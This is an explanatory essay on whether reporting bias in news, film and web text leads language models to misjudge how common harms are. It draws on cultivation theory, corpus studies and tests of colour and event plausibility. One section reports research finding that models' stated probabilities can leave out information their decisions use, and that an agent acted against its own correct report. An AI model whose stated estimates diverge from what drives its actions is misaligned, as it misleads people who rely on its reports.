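# Does skewed training data make AI models overestimate how common harm is?

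## The question, and why television research bears on it

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn most of what they know about the world from text that people wrote. News, fiction and web pages describe murder, war and disaster far out of proportion to how often they happen in ordinary life. Since the late 1960s, communication researchers have asked whether a similar imbalance on television makes heavy viewers overestimate danger. We can also ask whether language models overestimate how common harm is and, if so, whether the text they learn from is the cause.

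Terrorism killed 16 people in the United States in 2023. Hannah Ritchie, Tuna Acisu and Edouard Mathieu, in Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025), compared deaths from fifteen causes with the news articles that mentioned those causes. Terrorism's share of the coverage in the New York Times, which works out at about an eighth, was more than 18,000 times its share of the deaths. The ratio is somewhat inflated because the count includes articles about terrorism in conflicts, and many of those articles have nothing to do with American deaths, as Acisu (2025) explains in a methodological note of the same title. But if only one in a hundred of the terrorism articles concerned an attack in the United States, the ratio would still be about 180.

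If someone asks a model trained on this newspaper how common death by terrorism is in the United States, the right answer is a base rate, meaning how common something is in a stated population and period, before anyone knows anything about the individual case. Sixteen deaths is about one in 193,000 of the 3.09 million deaths in the country in 2023, but one in 21 million of its roughly 335 million residents. Both rates are correct, so nobody can mark an answer right or wrong unless the question specifies the population. A model that treated terrorism's share of the coverage as its share of deaths would answer one death in eight. An error that large is unlikely, but the newspaper's emphasis might still skew the model's answer somewhat.

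### What a language model is

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* uses the example of "The cat sat on the", where the model has to predict what follows. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers run the model over an enormous body of text, called the corpus, and adjust its internal numbers a little at a time so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The resulting model continues text but has no particular disposition to answer questions helpfully.

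Post-training is the later stage that turns the text predictor into an assistant. In one standard method, people ask the model questions and grade its answers, and the developers adjust the model towards answers that earn good grades. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) describes this stage for OpenAI's small model gpt-4o-mini, and notes that the model scores well on refusing requests in categories such as harassment, extremism and self-harm. So by the time a member of the public asks about terrorism, the model has already had training that dealt specifically with harm. If its answer then seems too fearful or too soothing, the newspaper text it learned from is only one possible cause.

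### Three things an "implicit estimate" can be

A model's "implicit estimate" of a risk can mean at least three things. These need not agree, so the model may not have a single estimate.

A model's estimate can mean a token probability. Given the words "The explosion was the work of a", a model will put some probability on "terrorist", which is a forecast of how writers continue such a sentence. A model that had learned to predict a newspaper perfectly would reproduce the newspaper's emphasis here, and would be right to, since that was its task. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, argue on these grounds against reading token probabilities as probabilities of events. They point out that the different stages of training call for different and possibly conflicting distributions over outputs. They would rather have the model write out a probability as part of its answer.

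That written number, the stated estimate, is about the event rather than the sentence, but it is still text that post-training can shape. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) mention in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that such training may lead a model to state systematically distorted probabilities while other quantities govern its decisions.

A model's advice or conduct can also reveal an assumption about how common harm is. If a traveller asks about visiting a Christmas market and the model recommends staying at home, it seems to assume that the danger is sizeable. But a probability is hard to infer from advice, because advice also depends on how bad each kind of error would be. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, use the rule that one should act whenever the probability exceeds 1/(*r* + 1), where missing a real case is *r* times as bad as a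 false alarm. With *r* = 19, the threshold is 5%. A model can therefore give very cautious advice from an accurate estimate if it treats a missed danger as much worse than a false alarm.

Yamin and colleagues tested how far models' stated estimates differ from their conduct in medical diagnosis. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. If the stated probability reflected all the information the model had, also knowing its decision would not help predict the true diagnosis. It did help, so the models' decisions carried information that their stated probabilities left out. The difference was small for the strongest models.

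Smolin and Wilder reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They used 500 cases in each of three settings: screening for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a hidden-role party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case they gave a model sixteen differently worded requests, some for a probability and some for a decision, and tested whether a single underlying number could account for all the responses. In the most capable models it largely could, and one stated probability recovered over 90% of that number's predictive power. Weaker models were less consistent, and often acted only at a higher probability when the prompt presented the choice as a bet than when it presented the same choice in terms of costs.

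This is fairly good news for anyone who wants to study models by asking them questions, with two reservations. Both studies concern individual cases with the facts in the prompt, and a base rate for a whole population is a different sort of question. A model can also be consistent and wrong. If it estimated every risk at three times its true size and acted on those estimates, it would look perfectly coherent. A model's answers and actions can also disagree outright. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a small OpenAI model move through a maze drawn in text. In three of the failures they examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and chose that direction anyway. Three cases are only an illustration, but they show that a correct answer to a direct question does not guarantee that the model will act on it.

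### Gerbner's hypothesis

The television research began with George Gerbner, a communication scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, whose Cultural Indicators project started coding the content of American television drama in 1967. The project's cultivation hypothesis holds that people who watch more television come to see the real world more as television portrays it. Gerbner and his colleagues restate the theory in a chapter of Bryant and Zillmann's *Media Effects* (2002), where they report that half or more of television characters take part in violence in a given week, whereas crime statistics put the share of Americans who are victims of criminal violence in a whole year below 1%. Applied to violence, the hypothesis predicts that heavy viewers will overestimate how many people are involved in it. It also predicts that they will absorb the less specific "message of a mean and a dangerous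 world" that Gerbner, Gross and colleagues (1980) attributed to television in *Violence profile no. 11*. "Mean world" became the standard name for the outlook in which most people are untrustworthy and look out only for themselves.

Those two predictions concern different kinds of judgement. A first-order judgement is an estimate of a frequency or probability, such as the yearly chance of being assaulted. A second-order judgement is a general attitude, such as mistrust of other people or the belief that the world is dangerous. Meltzer and Schnauber (2015), in *Specific Situations or Specific People?*, trace the distinction to work by Hawkins and Pingree in 1982. The original idea was that viewers' biased estimates lead them to form attitudes such as fear, but research has never clearly demonstrated that link.

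The distinction is at least as useful for models. A model might give the correct assault rate and still describe a city as frightening, or get the rate wrong without describing the city that way. Official statistics can show that an estimate of the assault rate is wrong, but as Gerbner's group acknowledged, no statistic exists for how far people can be trusted. A gloomy second-order judgement of that kind may be unreasonable, but it can't be checked against a count.

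### How far a model resembles a viewer

Television viewers and language models both learn from events that other people selected for novelty, drama or some other reason that has little to do with frequency. *Changing the World by Changing the Data* (2021) argues that any training corpus is a sample of certain people's speech and so carries a certain "picture of the world", which a model then learns to reproduce. *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models* (2024) draws on a theory of human judgement in which people use large samples of information quite accurately but don't consider how the samples were produced. For the New York Times, that would mean counting the terrorism stories correctly but not considering that editors chose them.

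In some respects Gerbner's theory suits models better than it suited people. His group emphasised long exposure to the whole range of programmes, and critics replied that viewers choose what to watch and interpret it as they like. A model does not choose its pretraining data. The group also held that viewers learn from fiction whether or not they can tell it from fact. A model receives thrillers and court reports in the same form, as strings of tokens, although a good predictor will learn to tell the genres apart because they continue differently.

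There is also some evidence that skewed media coverage can affect a model trained on it. Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Trained on Media Diets Can Predict Public Opinion*, adapted models to online news, television or radio content. The adapted models predicted how people who had consumed the same media answered survey questions on COVID-19 and consumer confidence, and the predictions were better for people who followed the media closely. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) cites work by Waight and colleagues in which further pretraining on Chinese state-coordinated media made models more favourable to the Chinese government. Both results concern opinions, so they don't show whether a model trained on crime reports would get the crime rate wrong.

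The comparison weakens at several points, probably most importantly because a model's corpus includes statistics. Heavy viewers of police dramas in 1975 didn't see crime figures alongside them, but a model's corpus contains mortality tables, crime surveys and epidemiology textbooks. It very likely also contains articles like the one from Our World in Data, which presents the figure of 16 deaths alongside the distortion it corrects. The rest of the corpus is also mixed, whereas cultivation theory developed, as AURA Lab's *Cultivation Theory* notes, when three dominant networks told broadly similar stories. The large web crawl that developers draw on contains newspapers but also, according to *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, a great many patents and pages from promotional sites such as Booking.com, and hotel marketers have no reason to dwell on burglaries.

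A model also has no daily experience outside its training text. In the 1970s and 1980s men outnumbered women on American television by about three to one, yet heavy viewers, who met women every day, did not conclude that women were scarce. If daily experience protects viewers from the crudest errors, models lack that protection. But experience can also reinforce what television shows. Gerbner and colleagues reported in 1980 that people living in high-crime areas were more susceptible to television's message, which their surroundings seemed to confirm. A model lacks that reinforcement too, so we can't tell from its lack of experience alone whether its errors should be larger or smaller than a viewer's.

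Television viewing has no obvious equivalent of post-training, which could raise a model's estimates of harm if graders reward warnings, or lower them if graders reward reassurance. The basic method of cultivation research also doesn't carry over directly. It compares heavy viewers with light viewers who are otherwise alike, but a finished commercial model has no otherwise identical version trained on fewer accounts of harm, so researchers have to train one.

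A few researchers have already applied cultivation theory to language technology. *Bias in human data* (Takan, Ergun and colleagues, 2023) adapted it to word embeddings, an older technique that represents each word by a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts end up close together. Among the words for vulnerable groups it examined, "elderly" was close to terms for illness and poverty in English and to physical insults in Turkish. The master's thesis *Digital Blue* (Dohmen, 2025) gave GPT-4, Gemini and human respondents the same open questions about police and neighbourhood crime, and found that the models were often more critical than the people on police trust and authority. Despite its title, *Algorithmic Cultivation* (2026) studies people, examining whether social media feeds change how users write. These studies deal with associations, sentiment and style, and none compares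 a model's estimate of how often something happens with the true figure.

### Two claims that need separate proof

That comparison would show only whether models misjudge frequencies. Suppose a model puts the yearly risk of dying in a terrorist attack at one in a million, when the figure for 2023 was one in 21 million. Its estimate is about twenty times too high. If it also gives one in a million for a harmless event that is exactly as rare, such as a particular kind of lottery win, the error comes from its trouble with very small numbers, not from the news. A model leans towards harm only to the extent that it overestimates harmful events more than equally common harmless ones. That difference is the harm-specific overestimate.

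Finding that models overestimate harm in particular would not show that skewed text is the cause, because post-training that rewarded caution could have the same effect. Accurate answers would not rule out an effect of the text either, since post-training might have hidden a bias from pretraining. Testing whether the text causes the error requires changing the text, keeping the rest of the training the same, and checking whether the estimates change.

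## How much more harm appears in news, film and web text than in life

If a model learned to exaggerate harm from its training text, that text must exaggerate harm. Researchers have measured this exaggeration most carefully for causes of death, because official statistics include a cause for nearly every death in the United States.

### Causes of death in the news

The Our World in Data comparison covered the twelve leading causes of death in the United States in 2023: heart disease, cancer, accidents, stroke, respiratory disease, Alzheimer's disease, diabetes, kidney failure, liver disease, COVID-19, suicide and influenza. It also included drug overdoses, homicide and terrorism because the media pay them so much attention. Together the fifteen causes accounted for 76% of American deaths that year. The comparison used Media Cloud, an open platform for analysing news, to count the articles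 that mentioned each cause in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Fox News website.

Heart disease and cancer accounted for 56% of the deaths but 7% of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism accounted for less than 1% of the deaths and more than half of the coverage. In the New York Times, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths, whereas heart disease caused 29% of the deaths and got 2.8% of the coverage. Comparing these two ratios of coverage to deaths shows that a homicide produced, on average, more than 400 times as many articles as a death from heart disease. Text is a distorted record of the world because different kinds of events have different reporting rates, meaning the average amount of text that one event of that kind produces.

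These figures count mentions of a cause, which only loosely measure the deaths reported. One murder trial can lead to dozens of articles, and an article about a new heart drug may not describe anyone dying. Not every violent or sudden cause got inflated coverage. Accidents caused 7.8% of the deaths and received 9.7% of the coverage in the New York Times, which is nearly proportionate.

The three outlets differed little. Fox News mentioned homicide somewhat more often and the New York Times mentioned terrorism more often, but a corpus that balanced left-leaning and right-leaning outlets would still contain the distortion. The pattern is also old. *Large scale analysis of violent death count in daily newspapers* (2020) describes earlier research which found that newspapers under-reported every form of disease and over-reported violent and catastrophic deaths, and that television and radio news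 were even more selective. It also cites a study of news magazines which found that Time printed images of death more often with foreign events than with domestic ones (31% versus 12%). An American magazine therefore reports violence from around the world, and a reader or a model could easily attribute too much of it to the United States.

### Deaths in films and violence in television drama

Films give even less attention to disease than newspapers do. *Hollywood's misrepresentation of death* (Beauregard, Danforth and Dodds, 2024) compared about 60,000 film deaths with American deaths in 2021. The film deaths came from Cinemorgue, a wiki where fans record who dies in which film and how. A program sorted them by cause, searching the short descriptions for terms such as "heart attack". Heart disease and cancer caused over a third of the real deaths but under 2% of the film deaths. Suicide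 caused 1.4% of the real deaths and 3.9% of the film deaths.

The study doesn't measure how far films exaggerate murder. Its script searched only for the leading causes of death, which didn't include homicide, so murders went into an "other" category that held 92.4% of all film deaths. Beauregard and colleagues also describe accidents as over-represented in films, but by their percentages accidents are under-represented, at 2.1% of film deaths against 6.4% of real ones. Even that gap may come partly from the method, since a fatal car crash counts as "other" unless its description contains one of the script's search terms. Fans also decide which deaths to record, and they may well leave out undramatic ones.

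The standard counts for television are in the Violence Profile, the regular report of Gerbner's project. Each year his coders watched a week of network drama, including feature films and cartoons, and two pairs coded every programme independently. They recorded violence whenever a character used physical force, hurt or killed someone, or forced someone to act under threat of being hurt or killed. They counted slapstick but not verbal abuse or idle threats. They also counted accidents and natural disasters, because scriptwriters put them there and they show characters as victims.

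Of 1,674 programmes from 1967 to 1979, 80% contained violence, and the average across all of them was 7.5 violent episodes an hour. Weekend children's programmes had the most, at 17.6 an hour, compared with 5.2 for evening programmes. Yet in 1979, for the third year in a row, no major character in the children's programmes killed anyone or died by violence. The number of violent episodes is therefore a poor guide to how much lethal violence viewers saw.

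Gerbner and colleagues compared the share of television characters involved in violence, 30% of all characters and 64% of major ones, with a real rate of 0.32 violent crimes per 100 people. The 30% share is more than 90 times the real rate, but it includes attackers and the victims of accidents, while the official figure counts only crimes. In a footnote, they also gave two other rates: 0.41 per 100 from police reports in 1973, and 3.3 per 100 from a 1974 survey asking people over 12 whether they had been victims. With the survey figure, the multiple falls to about nine. Television drama was clearly more violent than American life, but how much more depends on the definition of violence and the official statistic used, and the choice of statistic alone changes the answer tenfold.

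### Reporting bias

The same problem affects writing outside news and entertainment. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) gave the name "reporting bias" to the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. Programs that extracted general knowledge from text tended to treat frequent statements as evidence of frequent events. In a Google collection of about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, they found "murdered" 2.8 million times, "breathed" 725,000 times and "hugged" 610,000 times.

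Their example of vehicle crashes is more useful because it includes real frequencies. The last column below shows the number of mentions per crash.

| Vehicle | Miles travelled per crash | Crashes in the US, 2006 | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 388,000 | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 122,000 | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Plane | 79.7 million | 83 | 603,933 | 7,300 |

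The absolute numbers in that column mean little, because the web text covers crashes from many years and countries while the crash figures cover one year in one country. The differences between the rows are more informative. Per mile, motorcycles crashed about 650 times as often as planes, yet plane crashes appeared in the web text more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes. Each plane crash got roughly 2,700 times as many mentions as each motorcycle crash. Part of this gap is reasonable, since one airliner can carry hundreds of people, and it would be smaller if measured per death.

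Gordon and Van Durme offered two reasons for the bias. People leave out what their readers already know, in keeping with the philosopher Paul Grice's conversational maxim of being as informative as necessary and no more. People also write about what interests them, whether or not it is common. Neither reason is specific to harm. The phrase "won the race" appeared more than six times as often as "lost the race", although most races have more losers than winners, and "won the academy award" appeared over three times as often as "nominated for the academy award". *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) states the general rule that text under-represents likely events and over-represents unlikely ones.

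A model that absorbed this bias would therefore overestimate how common both triumphs and disasters are. So a test of whether it overestimates harm in particular needs harmless events that are as rare as murders and plane crashes and as interesting to write about.

The amount of reporting bias also depends on what counts as a mention. Gordon and Van Durme ran a second count with Knext, a program that extracts general claims from sentences, such as "a person may hug a person". It extracted 41,215 claims that a person may breathe and only 16,890 that a person may murder someone, which reverses the order in the raw web text. At least part of the difference arises because Knext discards claims about murder that don't mention a victim.

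### What training corpora contain

Gordon and Van Durme expected reporting bias to vary by genre, so its effect on a model should depend on the mix of genres in the corpus. The main source is usually Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation's archive of more than 300 billion web pages. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) points out that the archive omits pages that require a login, which excludes a lot of social media. Developers then filter the archive and add other sources. In the Dolma 3 mix, an open corpus from the project behind the Olmo 3 models, Common Crawl supplies 76% of the text, scientific PDFs 13.6%, computer code 6.9% and Wikipedia 0.04%, according to *SwaFlow* (2026).

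In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) analysed the Common Crawl part. They had a large language model label sample pages by topic and format, trained small classifiers to reproduce the labels, and ran the classifiers on a cleaned corpus of 200 billion tokens. They also examined what was left after two widely used quality filters. FineWeb-Edu scores pages for educational value, and the DCLM filter favours text that resembles a reference collection made up mostly of chatbot conversations. The table gives percentages of tokens.

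| Category | Before quality filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 9.0 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Creative writing | 1.9 | 1.3 | 5.4 |
| Encyclopedia-style articles | 3.6 | 15.2 | 6.9 |
| Academic writing | 2.7 | 9.7 | 4.9 |
| Crime and law (topic) | 3.1 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| Health (topic) | 6.5 | 14.3 | 7.6 |

News is a small part of this corpus. Personal blogs take up 22.9% of it and product pages 11.5%. Text about health is twice as common as text about crime and law, and more than six times as common after the FineWeb-Edu filter. The comparison is rough because each page gets only one topic, so a murder in a novel might count as literature. Many pages about law also have nothing to do with violence. Still, a much smaller share of the text in a corpus like this one is about homicide than in the New York Times, so the newspaper figures probably overstate the skew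 in a model's training data.

The FineWeb-Edu filter reduces the shares of both news and fiction, while the DCLM filter more than halves the share of news but nearly triples the share of fiction. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes how the web pages in OLMo 2's training data were those that a DCLM-type filter ranked in the top 10%. The share of news also varies by language. In the corpus for *Polish ModernBERT* (2026), news made up about 28% of the Common Crawl text, three times the share that Wettig and colleagues found, although the two teams used different categories.

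Developers don't choose these proportions to give a model an accurate sense of risk. In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) describe how they chose the mixture for Olmo 3. They trained many small models on different mixtures, used the models' scores on tests of mathematics, programming and question answering to predict which mixture would do best, and used that one for the large model. Wettig and colleagues showed that the share given to a topic like crime can depend on which test the mixture is chosen for. Their method raised the share of crime and law from 3.1% to 5.7% for MMLU, a test of knowledge in many academic subjects, and lowered it from 3.1% to 2.1% for HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense.

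Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Safer Pretraining* that filtering out toxic text probably doesn't remove much of the violence. They had GPT-4 Omni label three million web pages, a million each from Common Crawl and two filtered corpora derived from it, C4 and FineWeb. The labels separated "toxic" pages, which promote harm, from "topical" ones, which discuss it neutrally, as a news report or a history of riots does. Topical pages about hate and violence made up 1.2% of Common Crawl, 2.8% of C4 and 3.5% of FineWeb. Toxic pages on the same subject made up 0.2% to 0.3% of each.

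The filtered corpora contained two to three times as much neutral discussion of violence as the raw crawl. Mendu and colleagues attribute this to quality filters that remove shopping sites, so that news, health and law make up a larger share of the remaining text. A factual report of a murder is well written and doesn't endorse violence, so neither kind of filter is likely to reject it. The exact percentages are less certain because the labelling was least reliable for hate and violence, often confusing pages that reported an incident with pages that promoted one.

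More sober text can also show reporting bias. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2022) compared statements about the colours of objects in Wikipedia with people's judgements. For objects that nearly always have one colour, the colour mentioned most often in Wikipedia was right in only 35.5% of cases. The most frequent colour for penguins was blue, because Wikipedia has an article on a species called the blue penguin.

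The statistics in a corpus could offset some of this bias. Pages of structured data, such as tables and datasheets, made up 2.1% of the corpus that Wettig and colleagues analysed, and *Olmo 3* (2025) reports an additional crawl of scientific, educational and general sites considered valuable. But counting pages can't show whether a model uses a published homicide rate to correct the impression left by thousands of murder stories.

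### Common harms that text leaves out

Text overrepresents only some harms. Heart disease kills far more Americans than homicide, but the news underreports it, along with stroke, diabetes, and kidney and liver disease. A model that based its estimates on share of coverage would underestimate all of these conditions.

Much violence also goes unrecorded. The survey rate in Gerbner's footnote was eight times the police rate. The two figures cover different years and offences, but a gap that large suggests that police never recorded most of what victims experienced. Reporters who work from police files would miss those cases too. Abuse at home is probably among the harms most often missed, though none of these studies measured it. Text may therefore exaggerate murder while understating ordinary assault, and the official figure used to check a model's answer may also understate assault.

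A model that copies the emphasis of its text will overestimate how common terrorism, murder and plane crashes are, and underestimate how common heart disease and diabetes are. The result of any test could therefore depend on which harms researchers ask about. Researchers can't predict the size of either error from the published counts, because none of these corpus studies compares the number of passages about an event in the training data with the number of times it happened.

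## What theory predicts for a model trained on such text

If a model estimated how common an event is from the amount of text about it, we could work out its errors even without counts of training passages. It is harder to say whether training produces such a model.

### From share of events to share of text

Take a list of events that covers everything of interest in some population, such as all the causes of death. Let $p_i$ be the true share of event $i$, and let $r_i$ be its reporting rate. If there are $N$ events in all, $N p_i$ of them are of type $i$, and together they produce an amount of text equal to $N p_i r_i$. Dividing by the text about everything on the list gives the event's share of the text, $q_i$. The $N$ cancels out:

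$$q_i = \frac{p_i r_i}{\sum_j p_j r_j}$$

The denominator is the average reporting rate over all the events. So $q_i / p_i$, the factor by which text exaggerates an event, is the event's reporting rate divided by that average.

In Our World in Data's comparison, heart disease and cancer accounted for 56% of the deaths and 7% of the coverage, or one eighth of their proportionate share. The other thirteen causes accounted for 44% of the deaths and 93% of the coverage, or about 2.1 times their proportionate share. A death from one of these causes therefore produced about 17 times as many articles, on average, as a death from heart disease or cancer. Putting reporting rates of 1 and 17 into the formula gives back the 7%: 0.56 × 1 / (0.56 × 1 + 0.44 × 17) ≈ 0.07.

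Homicide caused just under 1% of the deaths but got about 43% of the coverage in the New York Times, a share 43 times as large. Heart disease caused 29% of the deaths and got 2.8% of the coverage. It killed about 29 times as many people as homicide but got about one-fifteenth as much coverage. A model that reproduced the newspaper's proportions would estimate that homicide caused more than 40% of these deaths.

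The figure of 43 probably overstates how much text each homicide produces. According to Our World in Data's methodological note, the search terms for homicide included "assault", "shooting" and "violent crime", so the count includes articles about violence that killed nobody. The general pattern is better supported, since a search of more than 200 American news sources gave similar shares.

Both sets of shares add up to 100%, so a model that overestimates some causes of death must underestimate others. But suppose the list covers everyone's year, including uneventful ones. Most people get through a year without being robbed or having a heart attack, and hardly anyone writes about it. This lowers the average reporting rate so much that a model copying the text would overestimate almost every misfortune, including heart attacks. It would also overestimate lottery wins, because the formula doesn't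 distinguish between harmful and harmless events.

### Why training rewards the text's proportions

*The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) describes the cross-entropy loss, which training aims to minimize. The loss is the sum, over every token in the corpus, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token based on the text before it. A token adds almost nothing to the loss if the model gave it a high probability, and a lot if that probability was close to zero.

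Imagine a corpus in which the only uncertain word is the cause of death in each article. Cause $i$ appears in a share $q_i$ of the articles, and the model gives it probability $m_i$. The average loss per article then splits into two parts, by a standard identity that also appears in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026):

$$-\sum_i q_i \log m_i = H(q) + D(q \,\|\, m)$$

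The first part, $H(q)$, measures how unpredictable the text is and does not depend on the model. The second part measures how far the model's probabilities are from the text's proportions. It is never negative, and it is zero only when $m_i = q_i$ for every cause. So the model with the smallest loss reproduces $q$, and the true shares, $p$, don't appear in the calculation.

The homicide figures show how strong the pressure is. Suppose that 43% of the articles name homicide and 57% name something else. A model that predicts those shares has an average loss of about 1.0 bits per article, compared with about 2.9 bits for a model that predicts the true shares of deaths, 1% and 99%. Training would therefore push the second model away from the true shares and toward the shares in the articles.

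Real models only approximate the minimum, and the match can get worse when they write at length. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) explains that a model always continues genuine text during training but continues its own output in use, so its errors accumulate.

### Why answers may escape the distortion

A real model predicts each token from the text before it, so training rewards it for matching the text's proportions separately in each context. After "Police have opened an investigation into the", the word "murder" is a good guess. After "The leading cause of death in the United States is", writers nearly always put heart disease, and the model with the smallest loss will do the same however many murder stories are in its training data. The 43% is an average over all contexts, and the model may never need to produce it.

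The argument is even stronger when the answer is a number. After "the share of deaths due to homicide is", the next token is probably a digit. A murder story that gives no percentage is no evidence about which digit to expect, so a thousand such stories can't outweigh a few dozen health reports that put the share at 1%. The model's prediction depends on which percentages writers publish. These may also have a reporting bias, since a figure for the most violent city or the worst year makes a better headline than the national average.

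A model could also correct for the skew. It could recover the true shares by dividing each event's share of the text by its reporting rate, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%. It would need only relative reporting rates, which it could estimate by comparing the stories in its corpus with the statistics. It could learn, for example, that sudden, violent deaths get hundreds of times more text than slow ones, and use that to correct its estimate for an event whose statistics it has never seen.

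Training rewards this correction only where knowing the true frequency makes the next word easier to predict, as it might in an insurance document or an epidemiology paper. *Event knowledge in large language models* argues more generally that knowing what usually happens helps predict words. But a model could get most of that benefit by remembering statistical passages, without learning any general rule about news.

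These three possibilities, which we can call copying, context and correction, make different predictions.

| | Larger models | Wording of the question | Events without published statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Match the text more closely, so errors persist or grow | Makes little difference | Same kind of error as for other events |
| Context | Remember more statistical passages, so errors shrink where such passages exist | Matters a lot, with better answers to questions phrased like statistical writing | Large errors, because stories are the main source |
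| Correction | Make smaller errors generally | Matters little if the question is clearly about the world | Small errors |

A correct answer about the national homicide rate would be evidence against copying, but it wouldn't show whether the model had corrected for skewed news coverage or memorized the figure. The last column offers a better test. For example, researchers could ask the model how often strangers follow people home and check its answers against a survey that was unpublished when the model was trained, though someone would have to carry out that survey.

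### Tests on the colours of objects

Early tests of these ideas used harmless subjects, such as the colour of fruit. *The World of an Octopus* (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2021) reported that "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitised books, an example of reporting bias. The paper tested whether models had picked up the same bias.

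To estimate the equivalent of $p$, they asked online workers to rate from 1 to 5 how often each of 521 objects appears in each of eleven colours, and converted the ratings into shares. For the equivalent of $q$, they counted how often each colour word came directly before the object's name in the digitised books, and divided by the total for all eleven colours. They then asked fourteen text-only models, each a version of GPT-2, RoBERTa or ALBERT, to complete sentences such as "Most bananas are".

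The models scored about 63 against the text counts and only 40 to 43 against people's ratings, on a scale where 100 means perfect agreement about the order of the colours. Agreement with people was lowest, by a small margin, for objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, whose colour writers have least reason to mention. In the digitised books, a colour word came before the names of these objects 5.6% of the time, compared with 20.3% for objects that come in any colour, such as shirts.

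This is roughly what copying predicts. The evidence is indirect, because the digitised books were a stand-in for the models' real training data, and the count missed colours mentioned elsewhere in a sentence. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues extended the tests to shape, material and size and found that larger models did no better, though all the models in both studies were small by later standards.

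In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) repeated the colour test on models with up to 540 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. They asked each model to complete the sentence "It is known that most bananas have the color", replacing "bananas" with each object in turn. The table shows their results when the prompt also included five solved examples. The GPT-3 sizes are outside estimates, since OpenAI did not disclose them.

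| Model | Parameters | Most typical colour right (%) | Agreement with people | Agreement with text counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text counts alone | – | 36.3 | 44.2 | 100 |
| GPT-3 Ada | 350 million | 20.5 | 25.4 | 42.2 |
| GPT-3 Babbage | 1.3 billion | 28.8 | 37.1 | 51.9 |
| GPT-3 Curie | 6.7 billion | 42.4 | 47.1 | 57.1 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 175 billion | 63.1 | 62.3 | 55.9 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 43.8 | 52.6 | 62.0 |
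| PaLM | 62 billion | 58.2 | 61.9 | 61.1 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 64.9 | 66.2 | 60.1 |

As the GPT-3 models grew, their agreement with the text rose at first, as copying predicts, and then levelled off, while their agreement with people kept rising. Copying also can't explain why the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models both got more than 80% right on objects with a single typical colour, when the text counts gave the right colour 43.9% of the time.

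The context in the prompt might have helped. The largest PaLM model got only 42.6% right overall without the five examples, compared with 64.9% with them, and a different phrasing raised the largest GPT-3 model from 55.5% to 62.2%. Liu and colleagues also suggested that the word "most" may have helped. People write about green bananas, but they don't write that most bananas are green, so a model that has learned what tends to follow "most" can answer correctly without having learned how writers choose their subjects. They also suggested that larger models remember longer passages in which the usual colour does appear.

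### Tests on unlikely and impossible events

Work on event plausibility is a little closer to the question of harm than work on colours, which don't involve events. *Event knowledge in large language models* used 1,215 pairs of short sentences, one describing a plausible event and the other a less plausible one. It counted how often five models without post-training gave the plausible sentence the higher probability.

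In one group of 128 pairs, swapping two nouns usually made the event impossible, as in "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". The models preferred the possible version in 93% to 98% of these pairs. In another group of 129 pairs, the swap only made the event unlikely, as in "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". The models preferred the likelier version in 74% to 84% of these pairs, while people's average ratings favoured it in 95%. Larger models did better on the unlikely events, but even the largest, with 30 billion parameters, did much worse than people.

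The study suggests reporting bias as one explanation, since people write a lot about unlikely events but hardly ever about impossible ones. If that is right, it matters for harm, because murders and plane crashes are unlikely but possible. But the study didn't count how often the events appeared in the training data, so it didn't test the explanation directly. The probabilities also depended heavily on the particular words. A sentence with common words tended to get a high probability whichever order its nouns were in.

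Two follow-ups from 2025 seem to disagree about whether models can do better. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) tested 35 models without post-training. They made the task harder by pairing impossible endings that fitted the topic with possible endings that didn't. For example, a car was given a parking ticket by either "the brake" or "the explorer". No model did better than chance on such pairs, and many did worse, preferring the impossible ending. In a separate family of models ranging from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, neither greater size nor longer training raised performance above chance.

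In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined models' internal activity instead of the probabilities they produced. They gave models pairs of sentences that differed in plausibility, such as chilling a drink with ice or with snow, and averaged the differences in internal activity across the pairs. They then checked whether the resulting pattern could sort new pairs correctly. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, it did so at least as well as sentence probability, even on pairs designed to mislead. How often the sentences appear in ordinary text probably doesn't explain this, because the sentences used to find the patterns were about equally common across the plausibility categories.

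Lepori and colleagues used the internal patterns of Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, and separately its sentence probabilities, to predict what share of people would call an event possible. In one example, the shares who said a person could stay awake for five hours, five days and five years were 100%, 53% and 5%. The predictions from the internal patterns were 94%, 67% and 25%, while those from the sentence probabilities were nearly the same for all three, at 59%, 63% and 60%.

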